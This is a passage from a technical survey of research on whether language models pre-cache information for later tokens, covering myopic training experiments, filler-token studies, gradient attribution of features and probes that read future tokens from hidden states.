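Multiplication is a less contrived test. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 10 million multiplication problems with numbers of up to eight digits. They wrote each number backwards, which makes carrying easier, and padded it with zeros to a fixed length. With a length of four, 73 × 45 = 3285 becomes 3700 * 5400 = 58230000. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

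Both kinds of model were perfect or nearly perfect when either number had no more than three digits. With a four-digit number followed by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99 percent right and the myopic model 26 percent. With the eight-digit number first, the scores were 51 and 41 percent. With two eight-digit numbers, both models failed completely. The benefit of pre-caching therefore showed up mainly on problems of intermediate difficulty.

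The zeros at the end of each number give the model extra positions where it could work on the problem. Earlier research found that small transformers can learn to use meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, in this way. To test for the same effect, Wu and colleagues trained more models on numbers of up to five digits, padded to a length of either five or ten.

The extra zeros improved the ordinary model, which, with padding to a length of ten, solved 99 percent of the hardest problems (five digits by five). They hurt the myopic model, whose score on the same problems fell from 39 percent to 5 percent. Predicting another zero takes almost no work, so myopic training does not encourage useful computation at those positions. This explains why the zeros did not help the myopic model. Wu and colleagues suggest that they hurt it because the longer input made it harder for attention to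 find the relevant digits.

They also suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret. If everything a model computes at a position is used to predict the next token, an observer has fewer possible purposes to consider. The results on multiplication show that this restriction would make models less capable.

### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens (about 294 million tokens) from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages.

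| Model | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic (reads the ordinary model's hidden states) | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the myopic model gives the true token a probability about 11 percent lower, as a geometric average. The local myopia bonus is 0.02 nats. The last model in the table has the same design as the others, but the keys and values of all earlier positions are set to zero, so it predicts each token only from the one before.

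Compared with that last model, access to earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats per token and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94 percent as much. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the benefit small language models get from earlier positions, and that the ordinary model gives up little accuracy on the current token to prepare for later ones.

However, the 94 percent figure probably overstates the role of breadcrumbs. The lowest hidden state at each position is the vector for that position's token, so later positions can access the earlier tokens regardless of what the model has computed from them. A better baseline would give each position access to the earlier tokens but not to any computation done on them.

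On a 100,000-token sample of books, the ordinary model had a loss of 4.67 and the myopic model 4.77. The myopic model did better at the start of a text and then fell behind, but the sequences were only 64 tokens long, so the gap had little room to grow. It might be larger over the thousands of tokens in a current training sequence, but the experiment did not test sequences that long.

### Larger models

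Wu and colleagues next tested whether the gap in loss between ordinary and myopic training depends on model size. They used eight openly available Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. They trained each model on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. From the 70-million-weight model upward, the gap widened with size. They concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion weights, but published the losses only as a graph, without numerical values.

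This conclusion is less secure than the GPT-2 result. The 640 million tokens were too few to train the larger models from scratch, so every run started from a checkpoint pretrained in the ordinary way. The cross-position gradient helped to build some of the checkpoint's features, and predictions at later positions depend on them. Myopic training no longer maintains these features and may damage them as it adjusts the weights for present predictions. Part of the gap could therefore come from damage that longer training would have repaired by finding another solution. If larger models depend on more such features, the damage would grow with size, as the gap did.

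The starting point could also have made the gap too small, because some of the prepared features may have survived myopic training. The "myopic" models would then still have benefited from pre-caching.

The training settings make it harder to compare sizes. The batch size, which is the number of sequences processed before each update, determines the number of updates in this table.

| Pythia models | Step size | Batch size | Updates |
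|---|---|---|---|
| 14M, 31M | 0.0004 | 512 | about 19,500 |
| 70M, 160M | 0.00012 | 512 | about 19,500 |
| 410M | 0.00012 | 256 | about 39,000 |
| 1B, 1.4B | 0.00012 | 128 | about 78,000 |
| 2.8B | 0.00008 | 64 | about 156,000 |

The ordinary and myopic runs used the same settings at each size, so comparing them within a size is fair. But the largest model had eight times as many updates as the 70-million-weight model, with smaller and noisier steps, so the models may have moved away from their checkpoints by different amounts.

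In *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (July 2023), a researcher who writes as janus described older experiments that suggest the same thing. At Conjecture, an AI safety company, janus and others had trained four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, on the same data. They tuned the training settings separately for each design, which reduces the risk that the settings favoured ordinary training. The myopic models performed only slightly worse at 117 million weights, but the gap grew with scale. Janus gave no figures, called the experiments preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as strong evidence.

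The post describes training the models rather than adapting finished ones. If the models were trained from scratch, they avoided the problem with the Pythia checkpoints, and the agreement between the two sets of runs makes it more likely that the trend is real. The size of the effect is still unknown.

Wu and colleagues also measured the two parts of the gradient at successive checkpoints of the 410-million-weight Pythia model. The part from present losses was always larger than the part from later ones, so they infer that the next token dominates training. But the size of a gradient at one moment is weak evidence about its total effect, because many small steps in a consistent direction can change a model more than large steps that partly cancel out.

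Later work has used smaller models. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap on simple children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 under myopic training and 2.53 under ordinary training. They also blocked more of the gradient. They stop it after the model has computed the keys and values of earlier positions, so a later loss cannot train how the model produces those keys and values from the hidden states. The difference of 0.76 nats may therefore reflect poorer retrieval of information from earlier positions as well as missing preparation.

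The 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia appears to be the largest model trained myopically in published work. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, is about 240 times as large.

### What a small gap can hide

A small myopia gap shows that a model of a given design could do almost as well without pre-caching. Wu and colleagues point out that a particular model of that design may still pre-cache a great deal.

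In a variation on the earlier toy case, position 1 stores a number $k$ that has no effect on its own loss. Position 2 adds its own adjustable number $b$ and has the loss $(k+b-3)^2$. Both numbers start at 0. Ordinary training changes them equally and ends at $k=b=1.5$, while myopic training leaves $k$ at 0 and ends at $b=3$. The loss is zero after either kind of training, so the myopia gap is zero, even though position 1 supplies half of the sum that position 2 needs in the ordinary model.

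The local myopia bonus is also zero in this example, because storing $k$ does not worsen the prediction at position 1. The bonus measures only preparation that competes with the present prediction. GPT-2's bonus of 0.02 nats is therefore evidence that the model gives up little accuracy on the next token, but it does not show how much preparation the model does with spare capacity. The figure is likely to be a little low, because the bonus is defined using the best possible replacement model, which training only approximates.

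The gap can also be small when the model makes a real sacrifice, because a large myopia malus and a large myopia bonus can nearly cancel. Separating the two properly would require solving a new training problem for each position in the sequence, so Wu and colleagues used the local bonus instead. It was low in GPT-2, which makes a large hidden sacrifice unlikely there. Wu and colleagues did not report the local bonus for the Pythia models, where the gap was wider.

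### Filler tokens in recent models

Nobody has published a myopic version of a current frontier model, but several groups have tested whether ordinary large models benefit from filler tokens, such as a row of dots. Since the next dot is trivial to predict, any useful work a model does on the dots must help it predict later tokens.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that a 2023 study of commercial models found no benefit from replacing written reasoning with dots. In 2024, other researchers got small transformers to use such filler, but only with training designed for the purpose. More recent models benefit without such training. In Ryan Greenblatt's tests, counting to 300 before answering raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 to 34 percent on questions that chain three facts together.

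Brauer and colleagues extended this to models with public weights, so they could examine the hidden states. They placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer and did not let the model reason in words. One task was to add a number to a numerical fact, such as Mozart's age at death, and another was to add two such facts. In the letter task, the model had to give, for example, the last letter of the capital of an Indian state.

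| Task | Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

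Filler before the question did not help, so the model benefits only from filler at positions where it can already read the question. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences worked less well. As the filler got longer, the gains levelled off and eventually reversed. A newer model, Kimi K2.5, also improved when it wrote the filler itself. Its score on systems of equations rose from 28.7 to 45.8 percent when it counted to 25 first.

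To check that the filler positions carry information, Brauer and colleagues swapped the keys and values stored at those positions between questions. In one test, the model had to add the same number to a different fact in each of two questions. After the swap, the answer to the other question rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. The filler positions therefore influence the answer, though the model clearly has other sources of information.

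Other studies found less consistent gains. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested several kinds of filler on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. None helped with arithmetic, all helped with counting variables, and the effect on multiplication depended on which kind was used. A later model, Qwen3.5-397B, solved 90.6 percent of the multiplication problems without filler. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised this by 1.5 points, but lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly zero. Filler can evidently change how a model treats a task as well as give it room to compute, so a change in score does not measure only the computation at the filler positions.

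*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested models of 1.7 to 32 billion weights on multiple-choice questions and found that the smaller ones tended to gain more from extra room for computation, possibly because the larger models could already answer many of the questions without it. This does not contradict the trend in the myopia gap, which compares two ways of training a model, while the paper compared two ways of prompting one.

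Large models can thus use positions with trivial predictions to work on a later answer. These studies do not show which part of training produced this ability. The cross-position gradient may have trained the models to use idle positions. But a model's weights are the same at every position, so at the dots it may also be running computations it learned elsewhere, where they helped predict the next token. Wu and colleagues separated these possibilities in their multiplication experiment by training with and without the cross-position gradient, but only for a small model on a single task.

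## Which features the later losses create

The myopia gap measures how much accuracy the cross-position gradient adds, but it does not identify the features this gradient builds. Rofin and colleagues trace individual features to the losses that trained them. They start by observing that transformers often compute things that are irrelevant to the next token. For instance, a model trained on the board game Othello tracks pieces that don't affect the next move.

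A feature here is a direction $w$ in the hidden states at one layer and position, and its value is the dot product $w\cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state. A feature counts as useless for the next token if an ideal predictor of that token could do without it.

### Three routes to a feature

Rofin and colleagues divide the gradient that can shape a feature in the hidden state at position 5 into three parts. The direct part comes from the loss at position 5 and passes down that position's own column. When a later position, such as 8, attends to position 5, its loss sends back the pre-cached part. The shared part is the rest of the gradient, which doesn't pass through this hidden state. It can still change the feature because it changes weights that the model also uses at position 5, an effect called circuit sharing.

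To separate the three, they compute the gradient twice, the second time treating the hidden state at position $i$ as a constant. If $\nabla L_j$ is the ordinary gradient of the loss at position $j$ and $\nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}$ is the gradient with that hidden state held constant, then

$$\text{direct}=\nabla L_i-\nabla L_i^{\text{stop}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached}=\sum_{j>i}\big(\nabla L_j-\nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}\big)$$

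$$\text{shared}=\sum_{j}\nabla L_j^{\text{stop}}$$

The three parts add up to the full gradient, so the split leaves nothing out.

The split is relative to one hidden state, so it does not match the triangular table of gradients given earlier. If the hidden state at position 5 uses information from position 3, the loss at position 5 also trains the computation at position 3. The resulting gradient is a cross-position term in the table, but it is part of the direct gradient for the feature at position 5. The shared part for position 5 also contains cross-position terms between other positions, such as the gradient from the loss at position 9 to the computation at position 7.

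### Influence over a training run

A large gradient need not have much effect on a particular feature. Rofin and colleagues therefore measure how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its value in the finished model. They define the mismatch between weights $\theta$ at some point in training and the finished weights $\theta^*$ as

$$R=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w\cdot h(\theta)-w\cdot h(\theta^*)\big)^2$$

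The influence of one part of the gradient is the rate at which a small training step along that part reduces $R$.

Suppose a feature has the value 0.2 at some point in training and 1.0 in the finished model, so the mismatch is $\frac{1}{2}\times 0.8^2=0.32$. In the next step, the direct part raises the value by 0.05, the pre-cached part raises it by 0.10 and the shared part lowers it by 0.02. Each part reduces the mismatch by about 0.8 times the change it makes, which gives contributions of 0.040, 0.080 and −0.016. The integrated influence of each part is the sum of its contributions over all the steps.

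The method needs two identical training runs. The direction $w$ comes from a linear probe, a formula fitted to recover some quantity from the hidden states. The researchers can fit the probe only after the model is trained, so they train the model again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, and record the influences during this second run. They adapt the calculation to Adam, the training method they use, which averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight. They keep a separate running average for each of the three parts and apply the same step sizes to all of them.

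The method can't be used on large models because a second run takes too much compute. The result also measures only movement towards the finished model's version of a feature, whether or not that movement improved any prediction at the time.

### Two tasks with known solutions

Rofin and colleagues first tried the method on two artificial tasks, using two-layer transformers. In Majority, a sequence begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three. The next ten repeat the most frequent token in the first ten, or come from the tied tokens if there was a tie. The feature of interest is the most frequent token so far. It has no immediate use while the next token is random, but becomes useful at position 10, where the next token first becomes predictable.

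In Conditioned Majority, the second half depends on which token most often came right after "A" in the first half. A transformer's first layer can mark each position where the preceding token was "A", and this mark is the feature of interest. The second layer can then attend to the marked positions and find the most common token among them.

The researchers trained ordinary and myopic models, and "untied" versions with one set of weights for the first ten positions and another for the rest. Untying the weights prevents the two halves from sharing circuits but keeps the cross-position gradient. The table gives accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten runs.

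| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Untied | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Myopic | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Myopic and untied | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Myopic models failed to learn Conditioned Majority because the mark never helps with the next token at the position that holds it. In the first half the next token is random, and in the second half it does not depend on whether the preceding token was "A". No position's own loss can train the mark, so circuit sharing has nothing to spread. Only the later losses that use the mark can train it. (With three possible tokens and frequent ties, a model can reach 76 percent without it.)

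Majority is different because the count is immediately useful from position 10 on, and the weights that learn it there are also used at the earlier positions. In the ordinary model, most of the influence on the feature before position 10 came through this weight sharing. When the researchers removed both the cross-position gradient and the weight sharing, their probes recovered the feature from the early positions less reliably.

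The attribution was less clear for Conditioned Majority. In the untied model, pre-cached influence produced the mark in the first half, as expected. The ordinary model showed no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect it had learned a less robust shortcut instead of the two-step solution.

### Pieces that do not affect the next move

Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board in which a move can flip the opponent's pieces. Researchers use it to study whether a model given only a list of moves represents the state of the board. Some studies recovered the board from the model's hidden states. Later studies found the representation fragile, especially for different boards that allow the same next moves.

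Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on random games of 60 moves. They counted an occupied square as useful at a given moment if changing the colour of its piece would change which next moves are legal. Probes recovered the useful squares better than the useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. They then measured the influences for 16 central squares at every fourth move. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the integrated influence.

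| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the pre-cached and shared influences are both positive. Two of the three parts of the gradient therefore still train the model to represent these squares, which explains why it represents them at all and why it does so less well than other squares.

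For useless squares, shared influence is larger than pre-cached influence, with interval midpoints of about 6.4 and 1.8. So even where a feature has no immediate use, preparation for later moves explains only a minority of its development. These figures come from a single training run, so the intervals do not show how much the result would vary between runs. The influences at particular squares were also noisy. Direct influence seemed to become less important relative to pre-cached influence later in the game, but Rofin and colleagues want more experiments before drawing a conclusion.

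### Why circuit sharing does not lengthen the horizon

Circuit sharing can look like preparation, because it puts features at positions where they have no use yet. Suppose the colour of a piece matters at move 24 but not at move 20. The loss at move 24 trains the weights that work out the colour. The same weights run at move 20, so the model computes the colour there too, and would do so even if no later position used that result.

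The cross-position gradient reinforces a computation at move 20 if it lowers the loss at move 24. Circuit sharing can also produce a feature at move 20, but for a different reason: the model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned for one move can appear at others where it has no use. Myopic training removes the cross-position gradient but keeps the shared weights, so circuit sharing continues. Finding a feature before the model needs it is therefore not enough to show that the model learned to compute it early because it helps later predictions.

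The shared influence in the Othello table doesn't measure this effect alone, because the shared part for one position contains cross-position terms between other positions. For example, training may have built a feature at move 30 as preparation and then spread it to move 20. The myopic version of the Othello model suggests that these cross-position terms matter. It kept circuit sharing in full, but its training was unstable, it never matched the ordinary model, and probes recovered the board from it much less well.

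### Grammar and story position

To study ordinary language, Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each training example was 64 consecutive tokens from a random point in a story. Over ten runs, the myopic models averaged 0.76 nats of extra loss, as mentioned earlier, and they did worse from very early in training.

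The researchers looked at 21 features. Ten were common parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and ten were common grammatical roles. The last was how far into the original story a token came, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training examples start at random points in the stories, so a model has to infer this from the text rather than from the token's position in the example.

Grammatical features barely depended on the cross-position gradient. Probes recovered them about equally well from both kinds of model, and in the ordinary models their direct influence was much larger than their pre-cached influence at every layer. This makes sense because the current word's grammatical role strongly constrains the next word. Grammatical features are therefore good candidates for breadcrumbs, which are features that training builds to help with the current prediction and that later positions can reuse.

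Story position, by contrast, had a larger pre-cached influence than direct influence in the two middle layers, and the pre-cached influence began to grow only after a transition during training. Rofin and colleagues take the transition as a hint that the model was developing a circuit involving the feature.

They conclude that simple grammar does not need pre-caching but coherent text does. The claim about grammar has better support. The claim about coherent text rests on the difference in loss, and story position is only one feature, so most of what the myopic models lacked remains unidentified.

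### Why the gap was larger than GPT-2's

The difference of 0.76 nats is more than six times the gap of 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, though the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | GPT-2 experiment | TinyStories experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers in each hidden state | 768 | 128 |
| Text | Search queries and web passages | Children's stories |
| Tokens processed in training | About 294 million | About 66 million |
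| Place where the gradient stops | Before keys and values | After keys and values |
| Myopia gap | 0.12 nats | 0.76 nats |

As suggested earlier, the myopic story models may also have been worse at retrieving information. In the GPT-2 experiment, a later loss could train the matrices that produce earlier keys and values. In the TinyStories experiment, the loss at a position could train those matrices only through that position's own key and value.

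The effect is easiest to see for the matrix $W_V$, which turns a hidden state $h_i$ into a value $v_i=W_Vh_i$. With the hidden states held constant, the slope of the loss at position $j$ with respect to $W_V$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial W_V}=\sum_{i\le j}\alpha_{ji}\,g_j h_i^{\top}$$

where $\alpha_{ji}$ is the attention weight and $g_j$ is the slope with respect to the output of the attention step, as before. In the GPT-2 experiment, the whole sum trains $W_V$. If the gradient stops after the values, only the term with $i=j$ is left. The matrix then learns only from how each position reads itself, and gets no signal about what later positions need from earlier ones. The same goes for keys.

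Retrieval is still possible because the query matrix continues to learn and can adapt to the available keys. The myopic models perfectly solved Majority, a task that requires gathering information from earlier positions. But Majority has a vocabulary of only three tokens, and real text is much more demanding. Training the same model on the same stories with both designs would test the hypothesis, but neither paper reports this comparison.

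Short training is another possible cause. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), which introduced the stories, reports a loss of 1.78 for a model with the same number of layers and width. Rofin and colleagues stopped training their ordinary models after 1,000 updates, at a loss of 2.53. Their short sequences may explain some of the difference, since a model predicts better with more context, but the models had probably not finished learning. A gap measured partway through training may exist partly because myopic models learn more slowly.

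Model size is a less likely explanation. In the Pythia experiments, the gap grew with size, so a model this small should have had a smaller gap than GPT-2. The kind of text may also affect the gap, although it is hard to say in which direction. For these reasons, the 0.76 nats cannot be used to measure how much preparation simple stories require.

### Giving preparation its own hidden states

If later losses shape the same hidden states that make the present prediction, preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one may interfere with each other. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tests this by giving each use its own hidden states. An extra "predict" token follows every text token, and the model makes its next-token predictions only at these extra positions. Later positions can attend to all earlier text positions but only to the latest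 64 predict positions, so any longer-range preparation has to happen at the text positions.

The extra tokens also give the model more computation. To control for this, the researchers trained a second design with the same extra tokens, in which later positions read mainly from the predict positions. The predict positions then have to both predict the next token and provide information to later positions, as in a standard transformer. The table gives the losses in nats on held-out text.

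| Weights | Standard | Extra tokens, uses combined | Extra tokens, uses separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

Separating the uses gave the lowest loss at every size. Monea and colleagues point out that its advantage over the standard transformer increases from 0.042 to 0.068 nats as models grow. But its advantage over the control stays at about 0.02 nats, so the increase comes from the extra computation. The conflict between present and later predictions appears to be real, small and roughly constant over this range of sizes. Its effect is close to the 0.02 nats that GPT-2 could gain by ignoring later tokens, although the two experiments measure different things. On text from other sources, the advantage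 over the control was larger, between about 0.05 and 0.10 nats.

For each kind of position, the researchers measured the ratio of the gradient's size from a loss up to 512 tokens later to its size from the immediate loss. As intended, this ratio was higher at text positions than in a standard transformer, and lower at predict positions. The trained models also relied on the prepared information. Letting later positions read only the latest 64 stored text positions raised the loss 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the equivalent limit did in the control.

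### Immediate and later effects in Gemma 2

Large models are too expensive to train twice, so Rofin and colleagues worked from the finished model alone for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights. They took its layer 15 features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a dictionary of 16,384.

For each feature, they found passages where it was strongly active, set it to zero at the position $i$ where it peaked, and measured how much the model's predictions changed over the following ten tokens. With $d_j$ as the change in the prediction made at position $j$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered probabilities), the ratio of later to immediate effect is

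$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i}d_j}{d_i}$$

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 nats and the later ones by 0.06 in total, $Q$ is 3. $Q$ approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence when the weights are close to their final trained values. The derivation of this result assumes that the model fits its data perfectly and that the changes are small.

Dropping features with little effect on anything left 14,565, with $Q$ values from 0.002 to 13,711. The highest belonged to a feature for class and method definitions in computer programs, and others near the top responded to control flow, function calls and software licences. Features near the bottom included ones for the article "an", French pronouns and, again, several kinds of code. An article has an obvious immediate effect because it greatly narrows the choice of next word.

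Features for code, mathematics, syntax and text structure were more common at both extremes of $Q$. The standard deviation of $\ln Q$ was 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for others, equivalent to factors of about 5 and 3.4 in $Q$. Steering supported the link only at the high end. When the researchers added a high-$Q$ feature to the hidden states while the model wrote freely, the output contained more code and punctuation than average.

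Rofin and colleagues suggest that pre-caching helps with tasks that resemble following a formal procedure, such as tracking the structure of a program. But the extreme values of $Q$ may have a simpler cause. In code, the next token is often nearly certain, for example after the first half of a fixed phrase. Removing a feature there hardly changes the next prediction, so $d_i$ is tiny and $Q$ is enormous, regardless of what the feature does later.

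A high $Q$ shows that the finished model uses the feature later, but it does not establish that training built the feature for later use. Circuit sharing could have produced the feature, and the ratio leaves out the shared part.

### Pre-cached features and look-ahead

Look-ahead is the finding that tokens beyond the next one can be predicted from a hidden state. Wu and colleagues proposed pre-caching as one possible explanation. If pre-caching were the main explanation, the features with the highest $Q$ should also be the most useful for reading future tokens from the hidden state.

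To test this, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict a later token from Gemma's hidden state at one position, one map for each distance up to five tokens ahead. They used the model's own final step to produce the probabilities. They then found the directions in the hidden state that each map relies on most and measured how closely each feature lined up with them.

The correlation between this alignment and $Q$ was negative for every map. Features that mostly affect the next token contributed more to look-ahead than features that mostly affect later ones. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, the explanation that a hidden state can be used to predict future tokens because neighbouring predictions need similar information. In a passage about cooking, for example, a feature for cooking helps predict the next word and also gives some information about the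 word three places later.

The result is good evidence that a future token can be readable from a hidden state without pre-caching. It is weaker evidence about how much pre-caching Gemma does, because a linear map can find only information that is already close to the form of a token prediction, and prepared information may be an intermediate result that needs further work. In the artificial task of Wu and colleagues, the model prepared the sine of a number, but the answer was a sum of ten sines. Looking for that answer in any one earlier hidden state would have missed most of the preparation.

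Five tokens is also a short distance for the features with the highest $Q$, since a class definition in a program can matter hundreds of tokens later. Both $Q$ and the maps come from the finished Gemma, so they cannot be used to determine how its features arose. A feature may have formed because it helped with later tokens and then gained an immediate use, in which case it would now have a low $Q$.

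## Reading future tokens from hidden states

Like Rofin and colleagues, who fitted linear maps to Gemma 2, other researchers have tried to predict a model's later output from its hidden states. Some studies can predict properties of a whole response before the model has written any of it, while others find little beyond the next few tokens. The results depend heavily on what the researchers tried to predict and which texts they used.

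### How a probe works

A probe is a small separate model that takes a hidden state as input and predicts something about the text. To build one, researchers run the language model on many texts, save the hidden state at a chosen position and layer, and label it with whatever they want to predict, such as the token three places later. They train the probe without changing the language model's weights, then test it on new texts.

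The simplest kind is linear:

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned parameters, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are four possible answers, $W$ has four rows of 4,096 weights. A probe that predicts a quantity, such as the length of a response, outputs a single number instead. Some probes add a layer of nonlinear units, so they can detect information that is encoded less directly, but they can also do more computation of their own.

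A probe's score needs a baseline. If half the stories in a test set are about a dog, a probe that always answers "dog" will be right half the time.

### From the next few tokens to the whole response

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, tested whether a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, contains enough information to predict several tokens ahead. Their best method moved a hidden state from one text into a run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, which consisted of ten vectors they had trained to bring out this information. For example, a hidden state from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" should make the model continue with "New York City".

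At the best layer, the method recovered GPT-J's later tokens with more than 48 percent accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a baseline that used only how often one token follows another. For the token after next, accuracy ranged from 26 percent where GPT-J was least confident about the next token to 95 percent where it was most confident. These figures somewhat overstate how much can be read from the hidden state alone, because the researchers tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and they gave it the true tokens in between. To predict "York", for example, GPT-J had the word "New" as well as the transplanted hidden state.

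Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tried to predict properties of a whole response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They studied four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights, along with the base versions of these models, which had only been through pretraining. The probes had to predict six things:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in the solution to a math problem
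- which of four animals would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question
- whether the chosen option would be correct
- whether the model would take the right side on a factual statement

The probes had one layer of up to 1,024 nonlinear units. They beat random guessing on all four tasks with a fixed set of answers. For length and number of steps, the researchers measured the rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe ranks all the responses correctly and about 0 if it ranks them at random. The table gives the results for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. For the last column, the researchers trained the probe on one collection of prompts and tested it on another.

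| Predicted quantity | Version | Same collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | Chat | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Response length | Base | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning steps | Chat | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning steps | Base | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The number of steps was as easy to predict from the base model's hidden states as from the chat model's, so pretraining alone can produce hidden states with this information. Within each model family, larger models gave better predictions. Accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

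If a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe can tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting French. To avoid this kind of shortcut, Dong and colleagues told the models to give their analysis before their answer, and left out stories that named the animal in the first two words.

A probe could also estimate the length of a response from the type of request, even if the model has not yet computed anything about how the response will end. A request to explain why oceans matter usually gets a longer answer than a request for a date, and a hard math problem takes more steps than an easy one. Random guessing is too weak a baseline to rule out this shortcut. A better baseline would be a predictor given the prompt but not the model's hidden states. The researchers also added examples from partway through responses, cut off several tokens before the animal or answer appeared,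 so some of the scores may partly reflect text the model had already written.

### Grammar and path-finding

A probe may also work out something that the model itself has not. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by measuring how much information two sets of hidden states share. They first trained a network to compress each set into a code, which is one label from a limited list, and then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. If $Z_A$ is the code for the text so far and $Z_B$ is the code for a later prediction, the mutual information is

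$$I(Z_A;Z_B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information between the codes is zero if they are independent. If each side has two equally common codes and the two sides always match, it is $\ln 2=0.69$ nats. The value depends on the number of codes, so the researchers compare values only within the same experiment.

Researchers trained small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on several tasks, including an artificial language with a fixed grammar. The code for the opening text shared the most information with the model's next prediction, and only about a fifth as much with its prediction ten tokens later. A model with 300 million weights showed the same rapid decline.

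The second task was finding a path through a graph. The prompt lists connections between numbered points in random order, and the model must write a path from point 1 to point 2. In one example, 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2 are both correct. On paths with two points in the middle, the hidden states on the prompt shared more information with the second of these points than with the first. On paths with four, the shared information stayed fairly high along the whole path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, but also suggest that the later point may simply be less uncertain.

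Each graph contained two correct paths and one wrong path, which shared no points with the correct ones. When a model wrote one correct path, its hidden states on the prompt also shared information with the other correct path. They shared 7.6 times as much information with that path as with the wrong one when the paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when the paths were long. The models solved 92 percent of the short problems and 60 percent of the long ones. Adding a loss for predicting further tokens raised the score on long paths to 85 percent but did not consistently change how far ahead the shared information extended.

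The contrast between grammar and path-finding may be due mostly to differences between the tasks. A grammar allows many continuations, so a token ten places ahead depends heavily on the tokens in between. In the path-finding task, the prompt determines which paths are correct. A short horizon on grammar is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot prepare further ahead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

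### Plans within written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested how much of this reasoning, and of the answer, they could predict from hidden states along the way. Their probe, Tele-Lens, transforms the hidden state $h$ at one token of the reasoning:

$$\tilde h=B\,\mathrm{GeLU}\big(A(h+e_\delta)\big)$$

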